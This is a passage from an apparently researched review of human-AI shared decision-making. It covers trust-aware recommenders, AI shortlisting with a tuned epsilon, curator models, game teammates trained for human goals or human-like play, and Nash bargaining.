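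This choice favours the adaptive learner, which tries to maximise something close to the score, while the other two may be maximising something else. Even so, its advantage over the non-learner with the uniform prior was only 5.7 points, and scores varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 14 to 19. The conference paper describes objective performance as unchanged, but 24 people are too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024) announced that team performance had improved, but the significant improvement was in participants' own ratings of how well they had done.

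The score also implicitly sets how much lost health counts relative to lost time. A mission lasts up to 25 minutes, so a 15-second delay uses 1% of the time. If health starts at 100 points, an injury removes 5% of it. With equal weights, the score therefore favours sending in the armoured robot whenever the threat is above 20%, whereas the simulation's costs never favour it at those weights. As with the cost functions for moving a shared object, the weights are hard to interpret without knowing the scales they apply to.

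Bhat and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the drone's report, which usually gave participants enough information to decide for themselves, so they made similar choices whatever the recommender advised. The adaptive learner learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway, which raised agreement and probably trust. If this explanation is right, people trusted it more even though it contributed little to their decisions. The experiments had no mission without a recommender and none in which the recommender decided alone, so they can't show augmentation or complementarity.

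A wrong model of the person can do more damage when the robot acts for itself. A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) paired people with a robot that had either a right or a wrong model of their attitude to risk. The wrong model significantly reduced the team's reward and the number of tasks it completed, both in simulation and with real people. With the wrong model, teams also took more risks when the person was cautious and fewer when the person was bold.

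Trust is also not a reliable substitute for a performance score when judging a recommender. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the scenario with the lowest trust had the highest productivity, and a scenario with an unreliable robot had the highest trust and the worst performance. The people in these scenarios were simulated.

### Priorities that change, and robots that keep their own

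The recommender treats the weight a person gives to health as fixed for the whole mission, although a player who is running out of time may reasonably start taking more risks. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, used an online study to learn how people's weights vary with the situation. In simulation, a recommender with these changing weights achieved better trust and team performance than one with constant weights, especially when missions covered a wider range of situations. The researchers chose the danger levels to bring out a difference between the two recommenders, and they have not yet tested the method with people in a live mission.

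Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, take the opposite approach and let the robot keep its own goal. Their robot car repeatedly merges into a lane in front of the same human driver, who may stop making room once she learns that the car always gives way. The planner minimises

β · (influence cost) + (1 − β) · (trust cost)

where the influence cost rises as the driver comes to see the car as a pushover, and the trust cost discourages erratic movements. At a β of 1 the planner considers only influence, and at 0 only trust. In a user study, the combined planner earned significantly more trust than planners built for influence alone, with comparable task performance. But 1 − β isn't a human weight, because neither cost measures how much the driver wants to go first. She may trust the car more because she can predict it, even though its priorities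 are no closer to hers.

An adviser can also match someone's choices without sharing their reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for work. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. The second appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons. When choosing whom to ask for advice, people most often picked the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite option (40% of choices).

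That preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, and their choices shifted towards the adviser that matched both their values and their decisions. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about which one to consult, and in 38% of choices about which one to let act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, but the results suggest that people who welcome an adviser's different conclusion may still not want the adviser to act on it for them.

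## An agent that shortlists and a human who chooses

The player in the building-search game could refuse any advice, so the result depended on whether she refused at the right moments. An agent can also restrict the human's options before she chooses. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which the agent removes the options it rates lowest and the human must pick from the rest. She no longer has to judge when to trust the agent, but she can't overrule it when it removes the best option.

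### Fighting a wildfire

The researchers tested the system with a forest fire game on a ten-by-ten map of tiles. At each step, the player clicks on one burning tile to put it out. The other burning tiles may set fire to healthy neighbours, most easily where trees are dense, and each burns out after three steps. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is over.

Like the lander's copilot, the agent is a neural network that estimates the value of each possible action. It learned from 150,000 practice games without a human. It lost a point for each tile that caught fire and received an extra penalty at the end of each game to speed up training. Its objective was practically the same as the players', so the game tests shortlisting without a conflict of aims. The agent and the player also see the same map.

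At each step the system scales the agent's scores for the tiles to between 0 and 1. It keeps every tile whose score is within ε (epsilon) of the best. It fades the rest on the player's screen, and she can't click on them. Suppose the four highest-scoring tiles score 1.00, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.20.

| ε | Lowest score allowed | Tiles the player can choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Only the tile with 1.00 |
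| 0.10 | 0.90 | The tiles with 1.00 and 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | Every burning tile |

The scale runs from 0, where the agent decides alone, to 1, where the human does. At 0.10 the player can choose freely between two tiles but can't pick any others. The test for the lander copilot's tolerance was very similar, but it limited what the copilot could execute, and the pilot could still press any key.

### Why the system adds noise

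The table leaves out a small random number that the system adds to every score except the best one. Without it, the shortlist would change abruptly as ε rose: with the scores above, the second tile would be missing at an ε of 0.049 and always present at 0.050. The players' results could jump at the same point.

The random number is never negative and is usually below 0.01. With it added, the second tile has about a 5% chance of making the list when ε is 0.03 and a 32% chance at 0.04, and it always makes the list at 0.05 or above. Straitouri and colleagues prove that this noise limits how much a small change in ε can affect the average reward. Trying one value therefore also gives information about nearby values, so one can search for the best ε without trying them all.

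### Searching for the best epsilon

The best ε depends on the mistakes that people and the agent make, so the designers have to find it by experiment. They treat this as a *bandit problem*, named after the slot machines a gambler plays to discover which one pays best. Each value of ε is a machine, one play is a complete game by a person using that ε, and the payoff is the total reward in that game.

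1. The algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and tries the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75.
2. It drops a half if its average payoff is too far below the better one.
3. It cuts whatever remains in half and repeats the process with more games per midpoint, until it has used up its budget of games.

With the researchers' settings, each midpoint gets 4 games in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third. The margin for dropping an interval halves every round. It can shrink because the averages become more reliable and because a shorter interval leaves less room for a good value far from the midpoint.

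The paper's guarantee concerns *simple regret*, the difference in expected payoff between the best possible ε and the one that the algorithm returns. With a budget of n games, the upper limit on this regret shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/(d + β))

where β sets how quickly the number of games per midpoint grows, and d measures how widely the nearly best values of ε are spread over the range. If β is 2 and d is 1, halving the limit takes eight times as many games.

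The guarantee covers the average over all players, so an ε that satisfies it could still be wrong for a particular player. It also holds only with a certain probability. With β at 2, as in the experiments, the paper's formula for the chance of failure gives more than 1, so it guarantees nothing about the search as the researchers ran it. A β of 5 would reduce the chance of failure to about 7%, but the first two rounds could then take 4,160 games. The search also needs an upper limit on how steeply the payoff can change with ε. The researchers set this limit at 150, but the one they prove is about 8,000 or more when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

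The researchers ran the search 100 times on payoffs from the study's recorded games. On average, it found a better ε than a method that spread the same number of games evenly over 100 values.

### What 2.31% means

For the main study, 1,600 people recruited online played ten games each, 16,000 in total. The researchers tested about 40 values of ε, spaced 0.01 apart up to 0.3 and further apart above that, with 400 games for each value. Players with an ε of 1 could choose from every option and provided the human-only baseline.

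At the best ε, humans choosing from the agent's shortlist earned an average reward 29.65% higher than humans alone and 2.31% higher than the agent alone. They achieved this complementarity even though the agent was far better at the game than unaided players.

Both percentages refer to the reward, which is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, with later losses counting slightly less. They therefore describe a reduction in losses, not an increase in the forest saved. If unaided players lost 40 of the 100 tiles, the pair would lose 28.1 and the agent alone 28.8. The pair would save about 12 more tiles than the unaided players but less than one more than the agent. The agent accounts for nearly all of the improvement, since it would cut the players' losses by 28% on its own.

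The agent had the whole map, so the human's small contribution can't have come from extra information. Players presumably corrected some of the agent's mistakes in ranking tiles with similar scores. In other settings, people may know more than the agent, as in Straitouri and colleagues' example of a doctor who has talked to the patient. Such a person might contribute more when choosing from a shortlist.

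The researchers picked the best ε using the same games from which they calculated the percentages. The highest of 40 averages is usually partly due to luck, so new players would probably do a little worse at that ε. This hardly affects the comparison with unaided humans, but it could remove much of the 2.31% lead over the agent. But players beat both baselines at several values of ε, and simulations before the study had already pointed to the range between 0 and 0.3. When the researchers pooled the games with an ε between 0.08 and 0.12, the players' rewards differed significantly from the agent's (p = 0.01). They don't report choosing that range in advance, so testing new players at a preset ε would provide stronger evidence.

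Straitouri and colleagues also say that their method, by design, never does worse on average than either party alone. They reason that setting ε to 1 lets the human choose alone and setting it to 0 very nearly lets the agent choose alone, so the best value of ε must do at least as well as both. But this applies to the true best value, which an experiment can only estimate.

The researchers acknowledge that one toy game is weak evidence about sequential decisions in general. The study cost £5,280, and they expect large studies of real tasks to be expensive. Their method also maximises average reward without accounting for safety or fairness, and it works only with a fixed list of separate actions.

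Another limit they name is that a single ε applies to every situation. This can give the player very different amounts of freedom from one step to the next. If the system rescales the scores at each step and only two tiles are burning, one scores 1 and the other 0, however close their real values are. With an ε of 0.10, the player then has no choice.

### A curator with other preferences

If the agent's objective differed from the players', the search for ε would still give them some protection, as long as the payoff was the players' own reward. A badly chosen shortlist would lower that reward, and the search would move towards longer lists. But a shortlist doesn't always become worse for people when the agent's preferences move away from theirs, as the example of Alice's navigation app showed.

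In Song and colleagues' general model, a *curator* ranks all the options by its own preferences and shows a person its top few. The person picks the one that looks best to her, but she perceives her own preferences noisily. They mainly represent her mistakes with the Mallows model, in which a perceived ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair of options it puts in the wrong order.

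Suppose a hiring manager truly prefers candidate A to B and B to C, but may perceive a different ranking. The probability that she perceives a given ranking halves with each pair it puts in the wrong order, so she perceives the correct ranking 38% of the time and the exact reverse 5% of the time. The table shows how often she picks A from different lists.

| Candidates she sees | Chance that she picks A |
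|---|---|
| A, B and C | 57% |
| A and B | 67% |
| A and C | 76% |
| B and C | 0% |

A tool with exactly the human's preferences shortlists A and B, her top two options. A tool that also ranks A first but puts C above B shortlists A and C. She does better with this second tool because she confuses A with C less often than with B. A tool that ranks A last leaves it off the shortlist, so she can't pick it.

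Song and colleagues' first theorem compares two curators that are the same except that the second swaps two options in its ranking. The swap helps the person if both options are among those she values least, and harms her if it moves a less valuable option above her favourite. This is because demoting an option makes her more likely to end up with each of the others, which is good only if the demoted option was worth little to her.

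The second theorem covers the case where only her favourite has any value. The best curator then ranks her favourite first and everything else in the reverse of her order, so her second choice comes last. The worst curator ranks the others as she does but puts her favourite last.

How much the manager values her second choice therefore matters a great deal. In the example below, hiring A is worth 10 to her and hiring C is worth nothing.

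| Value of hiring B | Manager alone | Aligned tool (shows A and B) | Misaligned tool (shows A and C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 7.6 |

The misaligned tool is the best of the three only while B is worth less than about 2.9. When B is worth 8, the misaligned tool is worse than no tool, because it removes a candidate nearly as good as A.

The manager's accuracy also matters. If each wrong pair reduced a ranking's probability by only a tenth, she would pick A on her own 37% of the time, little better than chance. She would then confuse A with C almost as often as with B, and the misaligned tool would be better than the aligned one only if B were worth less than about 0.4.

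Song and colleagues find the same pattern with longer lists. Misalignment harms the person when it affects options near the top of her ranking or when she is very inaccurate. It can help her if she is reasonably accurate, the two options that the curator swaps are far apart in her ranking, and another option is much better than both. These conditions don't cover every case. In one example with ten options, which of two curators is better for her depends on how accurate she and the curator are.

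The wildfire system shortlists the options closest to the best, which are probably also the hardest for people to tell apart. The second theorem implies that this would be the wrong shortlist if only the best tile had any value. But when the second-best tile saves almost as much forest, choosing it by mistake does little harm, and the player has a chance to correct the agent.

### Tools that also make mistakes

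The curators in these examples always show the same list, but a real tool may misjudge candidates too. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, 2023) summarises an earlier model in which the tool and the human share preferences and both make mistakes. If they are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, a tool that shows its top two options always achieves complementarity.

In the hiring example, suppose the tool shares the manager's preferences and makes mistakes at the same rate. Alone, each would pick A 57% of the time. If the tool shortlists its top two and the manager chooses, they pick A 60% of the time. If the tool is instead equally noisy but tends to rank C above B, they pick A 63% of the time.

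This gain depends on the manager forming her own view. People tend to favour the top item on a list, which psychologists call *anchoring*. If the manager adopted the tool's order, she would always hire its first choice, and the pair would do no better than the tool alone, at 57%. Donahue and her co-authors prove that complete anchoring rules out complementarity, regardless of the list's length or the human's accuracy. The wildfire game gave players little to anchor on, because it faded some tiles but didn't rank the rest.

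The model also predicts that complementarity is harder to achieve when the algorithm is more accurate than the human. The human makes the final choice, so her accuracy matters more than the algorithm's, which only determines whether the best option is on the list. The small gain over the agent alone in the wildfire study fits this prediction.

### One shortlist for many people

A tool usually serves many people with different preferences. Suppose 90% of managers rank the candidates A, B, C and the other 10% rank them C, B, A, and each manager cares only about hiring her favourite. A manager of either type who chooses alone hires her favourite 57% of the time. A list of A and B raises this to 67% for the majority but lowers it to zero for the minority. A list of A and C raises it to 76% for both types, so the tool achieves uplift.

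Song and colleagues prove that this solution works whenever each person values only her favourite, the list has room for everyone's favourite, and at least one option is nobody's favourite. In other cases, it may be impossible to help everyone. Their fourth theorem shows that determining whether any curator could help everyone is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method is fast enough in every large case.

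Their third theorem concerns the average benefit across all users. A curator that maximises this average never needs randomness, because if one list gives the highest average, sometimes showing a different list can't raise it. Finding that list is also NP-hard in general, although a standard optimisation method took less than three minutes in every case they tried, including one with 20 options and 720 types of user.

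However, maximising the average can hurt a minority, and some randomness may help. If the curator occasionally includes an option that only a few people like, those people gain a lot because they will probably pick it, while everyone else loses little because they will mostly ignore it. Song and colleagues prove that a noisy curator sometimes achieves uplift when a more accurate one with the same preferences doesn't.

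They also tested the model on about 5,000 people's real rankings of sushi, using five kinds of sushi, a menu of three, and simulated mistakes. As the simulated diners became more accurate, any single menu eventually helped a smaller share of them, since people who rarely make mistakes have little to gain from a shorter menu. The menu with the highest average benefit helped far fewer people than the one designed to help as many as possible. A menu based on the most common ranking did fairly well by both measures.

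The model assumes that the curator knows how preferences are distributed in the population, and that a first choice is worth the same to everyone, as is a second choice, and so on. It leaves out anchoring, because the order in which people see the options has no effect. It also doesn't count the time and effort a short list saves, although a manager with 500 applications uses a shortlisting tool mainly because she can't interview everyone.

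### How a restricted choice feels

These models and the wildfire study evaluate a shortlist by the final choice, but limiting people's options can also affect how they feel about the work. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short videos that ended in an emergency, such as a low battery or an obstacle, and had seven seconds after each to choose an action. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left one, two, four or all six actions selectable and greyed out the rest. In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and it was always selectable.

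People with only one selectable action saved the drone significantly more often than the other groups, and decided faster. This was almost guaranteed, since they could fail only by not clicking in time. The AI alone would have had a perfect score by construction, so no human-AI team could have outperformed it.

More surprisingly, people with two or four options were not significantly more accurate overall than people with all six. The wrong actions that stayed selectable were the ones people had chosen most often in an earlier study, so the AI had mostly greyed out actions that few would have picked anyway. This fits Song and colleagues' model, in which a shortlist helps by removing the options a person confuses with the best one.

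The group with one option felt significantly less autonomous than every other group. They also found the task significantly less meaningful than the groups with two or six options did. The table gives the averages estimated by the researchers' statistical model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Selectable actions | Autonomy, round 1 | Autonomy, round 9 | Meaningfulness, round 1 | Meaningfulness, round 9 |
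|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Two | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Four | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Six | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

The gap between one option and several grew over the session, although participants used the system for only about ten minutes. Motivation didn't differ significantly between the groups. Faas and colleagues suspect that motivation would decline over a longer period, because research on ordinary jobs links it to how meaningful people find their work.

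Among participants with at least two options, accuracy was about five percentage points higher for each extra point of felt autonomy. But participants rated their autonomy after learning whether they had saved the drone, and success may have made them feel more in control. The experiment therefore doesn't show that feeling autonomous improved their decisions.

There is still little evidence from longer use. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed people who reviewed chats over three months. One participant wanted more than the two available decisions, and another avoided this limit by passing some cases to teaching assistants. But participants generally felt free to choose how they worked, and autonomy was not among their main concerns.

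People may also work around a restriction in ways that damage the system. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers who mainly entered information into an AI system and told applicants its decision. Some began to manipulate the information they entered to regain influence over the result.

In the drone study, giving people two options restored most of their feeling of autonomy. Designers could therefore remove many bad options without making people feel controlled, but Faas and colleagues warn that designers could also offer pseudo-choices that make no practical difference. The hiring manager's best shortlist is close to a pseudo-choice when only A has any value to her, since C is listed mainly because she is unlikely to choose it. She benefits from that list because the tool has correctly identified her favourite. If it had listed B and C instead, she might feel just as free,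 even though neither has any value to her.

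## Game-playing teammates that serve the human's goals as well as winning

In a team game, the agent and the human act together throughout the match, whereas a shortlisting agent finishes its work before the human chooses. Each teammate's moves affect what the other can achieve, and the joint decision is the team's combined play. Both have winning as a goal, but people also play for enjoyment, and an agent trained only to win may interfere with that enjoyment.

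Honor of Kings is a battle game for two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying the crystal in the other side's base. Wukong, an existing agent trained only to win, can easily beat highly skilled people. But as a teammate, it competes with its human teammates for resources and often ignores what they are trying to do.

In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) retrained Wukong to be a better partner. They first asked 30 experienced players to vote for up to five goals they pursue in a match. Winning made the top five, along with a high MVP ("most valuable player") score, taking part in team fights, highlights such as double and triple kills, and collecting resources. The MVP score got more votes than winning.

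The retrained agent maximises a weighted sum:

total = task reward + α · human reward

The agent earns the task reward for progress towards winning. It earns the human reward when the human makes progress towards the other four goals. For example, it gets 1 point for each of her kills and 2 for each highlight. Gao and colleagues set α to 2, which corresponds to a human weight w of 2/3 if the two rewards are on comparable scales.

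### Rewarding only the improvement

A skilled player earns many of these points without help, so the training method, *reinforcement learning from human gain*, is meant to reward the agent only for what it adds.

1. The ordinary Wukong agent plays many matches beside a simulated human, a program about as good as the top 1% of players. A neural network learns to predict how many points the human will go on to earn from any position. This prediction is the baseline.
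2. The new agent starts as a copy of Wukong and plays beside the same simulated human. For each of its moves, the system calculates the *human gain*, which is the points the human went on to earn minus the baseline.
3. Another network learns the average gain of the moves that helped, leaving out those with a gain of zero or less. This average is the expected *positive human gain*.
4. Training makes a move more likely when its training signal is positive and less likely when the signal is negative:

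signal = task advantage + α · (human gain − expected positive human gain)

The task advantage is how much more task reward followed the move than the agent averages from that position. Half of the training matches used agent-only teams, because the agent became worse at winning when it trained only alongside the simulated human.

Suppose the human would earn 10 points beside the ordinary agent. The table compares two ways to credit the new agent for her score.

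| What the new agent does | Human's points | Credit for her total | Credit for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows her without helping | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Protects her in a fight | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Takes a monster she wanted | 8 | 8 | −2 |

Under the first method, the agent earns 10 points of credit for following her without helping, all of them for things she would have done anyway. If the team loses 5 points of task reward because the agent is away from the rest of the map, then with α at 2 the agent still has a net gain of 15 points under the first method, but a net loss of 5 under the second.

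Gao and colleagues trained a comparison agent on the simulated human's total points. The agent followed her throughout the match, apparently to raise her participation and highlights. It improved all four of her goals, but its win rate dropped sharply over 10,000 simulated games. The agent trained on gains improved most of the goals even more, and its win rate fell only slightly.

The example doesn't fully explain the difference. If the agent defended a tower while the human earned her usual 10 points, it would get the same 10 points of credit as for following her, and subtracting 10 from every option wouldn't change their order. The comparison agent's training also measured each result against the human's average, in its case her average when playing beside the agent's current version. The fixed baseline may have helped by making the training signal steadier, or the improvement may have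 come from filtering out unhelpful moves. Gao and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

### Thirty players and 600 matches

The human tests used the same 30 players, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four agent teammates, either all Wukong or all the new agent, and didn't know which. Their opponents were always four Wukong agents and the simulated human. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions to match those of highly skilled people. They left out the agent trained on the human's total points because it rarely won, so the evidence against it comes only from simulation.

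| Measure | Top 1% with Wukong | Top 1% with new agent | Top 30% with Wukong | Top 30% with new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Gaming experience (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

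Both groups did significantly better on all four personal goals with the new agent. The weaker players did better with it than the stronger players did with Wukong. A rating of 3 meant about as good as playing with human teammates. The new agent scored about a point above that, while Wukong scored at or below it. One participant complained that the Wukong agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued".

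Players won less often with the new agent, by 5.3 percentage points in the stronger group and 4 in the weaker one. If each agent played half of the matches, that is 14 fewer wins out of 300, which could be due to chance. But the win rate also fell in simulation, and an agent that divides its effort between two aims is likely to win somewhat less often.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the better experience outweighed the lost wins. The ratings support this conclusion, although two features of the study favoured the new agent. The instructions told participants that their teammates would help them with their individual goals, which Wukong had not been trained to do, so its behaviour may have seemed like a broken promise. The stakes were also low, since participants received $5 for each match and $2 more for a win, and the lower win rate therefore cost them about 9 cents a match. Players trying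 to climb a league table might mind losing more.

The study compares two kinds of teammate but lacks the usual baselines of the human alone and the agents alone. One person can't play a five-player side alone, and the researchers report no matches in which five agents played without a human. The study therefore can't show augmentation or complementarity in the usual sense.

### Choosing when to help

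The designers chose α after trying several values in simulation. Higher values served the human's goals better but lowered the win rate. Very high values also started to reduce her MVP score, because some of her goals depend on the team doing well.

Gao and colleagues also built a switch that changes the balance during a match. Wukong's original network estimates how well the match is going, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent helps the human while that estimate is above a threshold and otherwise plays to win. In simulation, raising the threshold so that the agent helped less often increased the win rate and reduced the human's personal achievements.

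They suggest setting the threshold to suit the player. This would address a weakness of the main design, which uses the same four goals and the same α for everyone. A player who cares only about winning is worse off with an agent that gives up a useful monster so that she can take it.

### Staying close to human play

Another way to make an agent a better partner is to penalise it for playing unlike a human. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, gave an agent the objective

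expected reward − λ · D(π, τ)

where π is the agent's policy and τ is a policy that a neural network learned by imitating recorded human games. D is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π, τ) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / τ(a)]

The sum runs over all possible moves a. D is 0 when the agent chooses each move as often as the imitation policy does, and it grows quickly when the agent favours moves that people rarely make. When λ is small, the agent plays mostly for reward, and as λ grows, it plays more like the people in the recordings.

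If Q(a) is the expected reward of move a, the best policy makes each move with a probability proportional to

τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 1 point more.

| λ | How often the agent plays B |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9% |

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the reward, just as the effect of a weight in a sum of costs depends on the scale of the costs.

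A program can play more like people without playing worse. Jacob and colleagues tested a closely related form of search in chess and Go. In chess, a network trained only to imitate players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding a moderate amount of search raised this to 54.3% and made the program much stronger, while too much search lowered it to 52.4%. Strong players plan ahead, so a program that also plans can imitate them better than one that only copies typical moves.

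#### Diplomacy

In 2022, researchers at Meta used this idea in two games that require cooperation. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. Only one can win, but players can hardly succeed without supporting one another's units. The researchers used a version that doesn't allow talking, so players have to work out each other's intentions from the moves.

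Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained an agent called Diplodocus. It predicted other players' moves using a range of values for λ, which sets how closely a player sticks to human habits. The range ran from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, it chose its own moves with λ at 0.0001, so it played mainly for its own score while expecting the others to play like humans.

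Four agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans, who didn't know which player was the agent. An equal share of the points would be 14.3%. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 players who played at least five games. An agent that learned only by playing against itself, without human data, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd.

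Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. They asked three expert players to review the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

#### Hanabi

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. In the version used here, a team that makes three wrong plays scores 0.

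In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 240,000 online games to build a model of human players at several skill levels. They then trained an agent to play well with that model without straying far from human habits. During each game, the agent also searched ahead to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations. For comparison, they trained a simpler agent to play with a plain imitation of humans, with no penalty for unusual moves.

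They recruited 56 people of varying skill, who each played once with a human expert and once with each agent.

| Partner | Average score, all 56 people | Average score, the 14 expert players among them |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 14.5 | 23.1 |
| Simpler agent | 16.7 | 16.9 |
| Human-regularised agent | 17.2 | 19.3 |

On average, people scored higher with either agent than with a human expert they had never met, but the standard errors were about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The difference in scores between the two agents wasn't significant. Experts did best with other experts, probably because they share a few well-known conventions for giving hints.

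In a separate test, experts played repeatedly with both agents. They averaged 22.2 points with the regularised agent and 21.2 with the simpler one (p = 0.097), and got perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games respectively (p = 0.058). These results favour the penalty but don't establish that it helps. Hu and colleagues had too few games to test the parts of their method separately.

### Copying people is not serving them

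λ measures how closely an agent follows typical human behaviour, so it isn't a human weight. The human partner's wishes don't appear anywhere in the formula unless the reward already includes them. In Hanabi it does, because the partners share one score, and human-like play makes the agent easier to work with. In Diplomacy the reward is the agent's own score, and its understanding of people helps it to beat them.

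Imitation also copies people's mistakes. Alice takes the wrong route 10% of the time, so an app that imitated her perfectly would too. In Honor of Kings, an agent that imitated ordinary players would presumably take a monster its teammate wanted as often as those players do. Raising λ would make such an agent play more like a typical player, whereas raising α in the Tencent design makes the agent do more to achieve the goals that players said they had.

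The methods need different information. The Tencent agent needs a list of what players want and a way to score it. The penalty for unusual play needs only recordings of people playing, which are often easier to get. However, recordings show what people did, not whether they were happy with it.

### Which teammates people choose

Both methods assume that designers know what makes a good teammate. Mayer and colleagues tested this assumption directly with the interception game, in which people rarely chose the agent that ignored their plans. The 287 participants played half of the session with at most 5 targets on the screen and the other half with at most 15. All five agents used the same planning program, but four also had simple rules for taking the human into account.

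| Rule the agent follows | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the human's plans | 20% | 23% |
| Leave alone the targets she is heading for | 65% | 62% |
| Also stay in the other half of the field | 49% | 68% |
| Also pause for about as long as she does between targets | 50% | 54% |
| Also go for the lowest-value targets | 67% | 44% |

Human-agent pairs lost very few points when the agent left the human's targets alone. With many targets, these pairs scored slightly, but not significantly, more than pairs whose agent ignored the human. With few targets, they had the second-highest score, close behind the first. The agent earned fewer points itself, but its partner earned more.

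The best way for an agent to be considerate depended on how many targets there were. When targets were scarce, people liked an agent that left them the valuable ones. When there were plenty for both, the same behaviour wasted the agent's time, and its popularity fell from 67% to 44%.

When there were few targets, people were much less likely to choose an agent that often took targets they had already selected. They also disliked falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. A model based on scores and behaviour, including how often agents took such targets, correctly predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A model based on participants' ratings of the agents predicted more than 80%.

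*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly weak link between score and preference in Hanabi. Each of the 241 participants played four games with each of two agents from a pool of eight, then rated each partner's teamwork. The study paid participants an extra dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to care about points.

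The correlation between the team's score and the teamwork rating was 0.35. Much of that was due to one agent that chose its moves at random, which people rated lowest. Without it the correlation was 0.20, so differences in score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The variety of an agent's moves was a somewhat better predictor, at 0.30, but no measure predicted ratings strongly. Two agents that had scored best with a wide range of other programs got low ratings from people. Siu and colleagues couldn't include agents that imitate humans, because the developers hadn't released them, so the study doesn't test whether people prefer human-like partners.

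Obvious mistakes seemed to matter more to participants than the final score. Participants could press a button whenever their partner's last move looked questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed the agent playing a card, the agent already had enough information to know it couldn't play that card. Leaving out the random agent, the statistical model associates each percentage-point increase in how often an agent discarded cards known to be playable with a 9-point drop in its teamwork rating, on a 35-point scale. But the other agents made this mistake in at most 0.5% of their moves when playing with other programs, so the full 9-point drop is an extrapolation.

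A good move can also look like a mistake. Siu and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which observers first took for an error and later saw as the key to its win. A teammate might stop cooperating after such a move, whereas an opponent doesn't need to trust it. Siu and colleagues therefore suggest either training agents to avoid moves that people will take for mistakes or having someone explain such moves to the human in advance.

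## Bargaining, shifting weights and alternating control

In most of the cases so far, including the Honor of Kings agent, designers picked the number that sets the balance. Game theorists have looked for rules that derive the balance from facts about the situation, such as what each party could get without the other or how well each predicts events. These rules apply to almost any joint decision, but they have much less experimental support than the copilots and shortlists.

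### Multiplying the gains

Bargaining theory studies parties who could all gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they don't agree. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of gains over that point:

(human's utility − her disagreement utility) × (agent's utility − its disagreement utility)

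Suppose a human and an agent have three options, and failing to agree would give the human 2 and the agent 1.

| Option | Human's utility | Agent's utility | Sum | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 13 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 12 | 1 × 8 = 8 |

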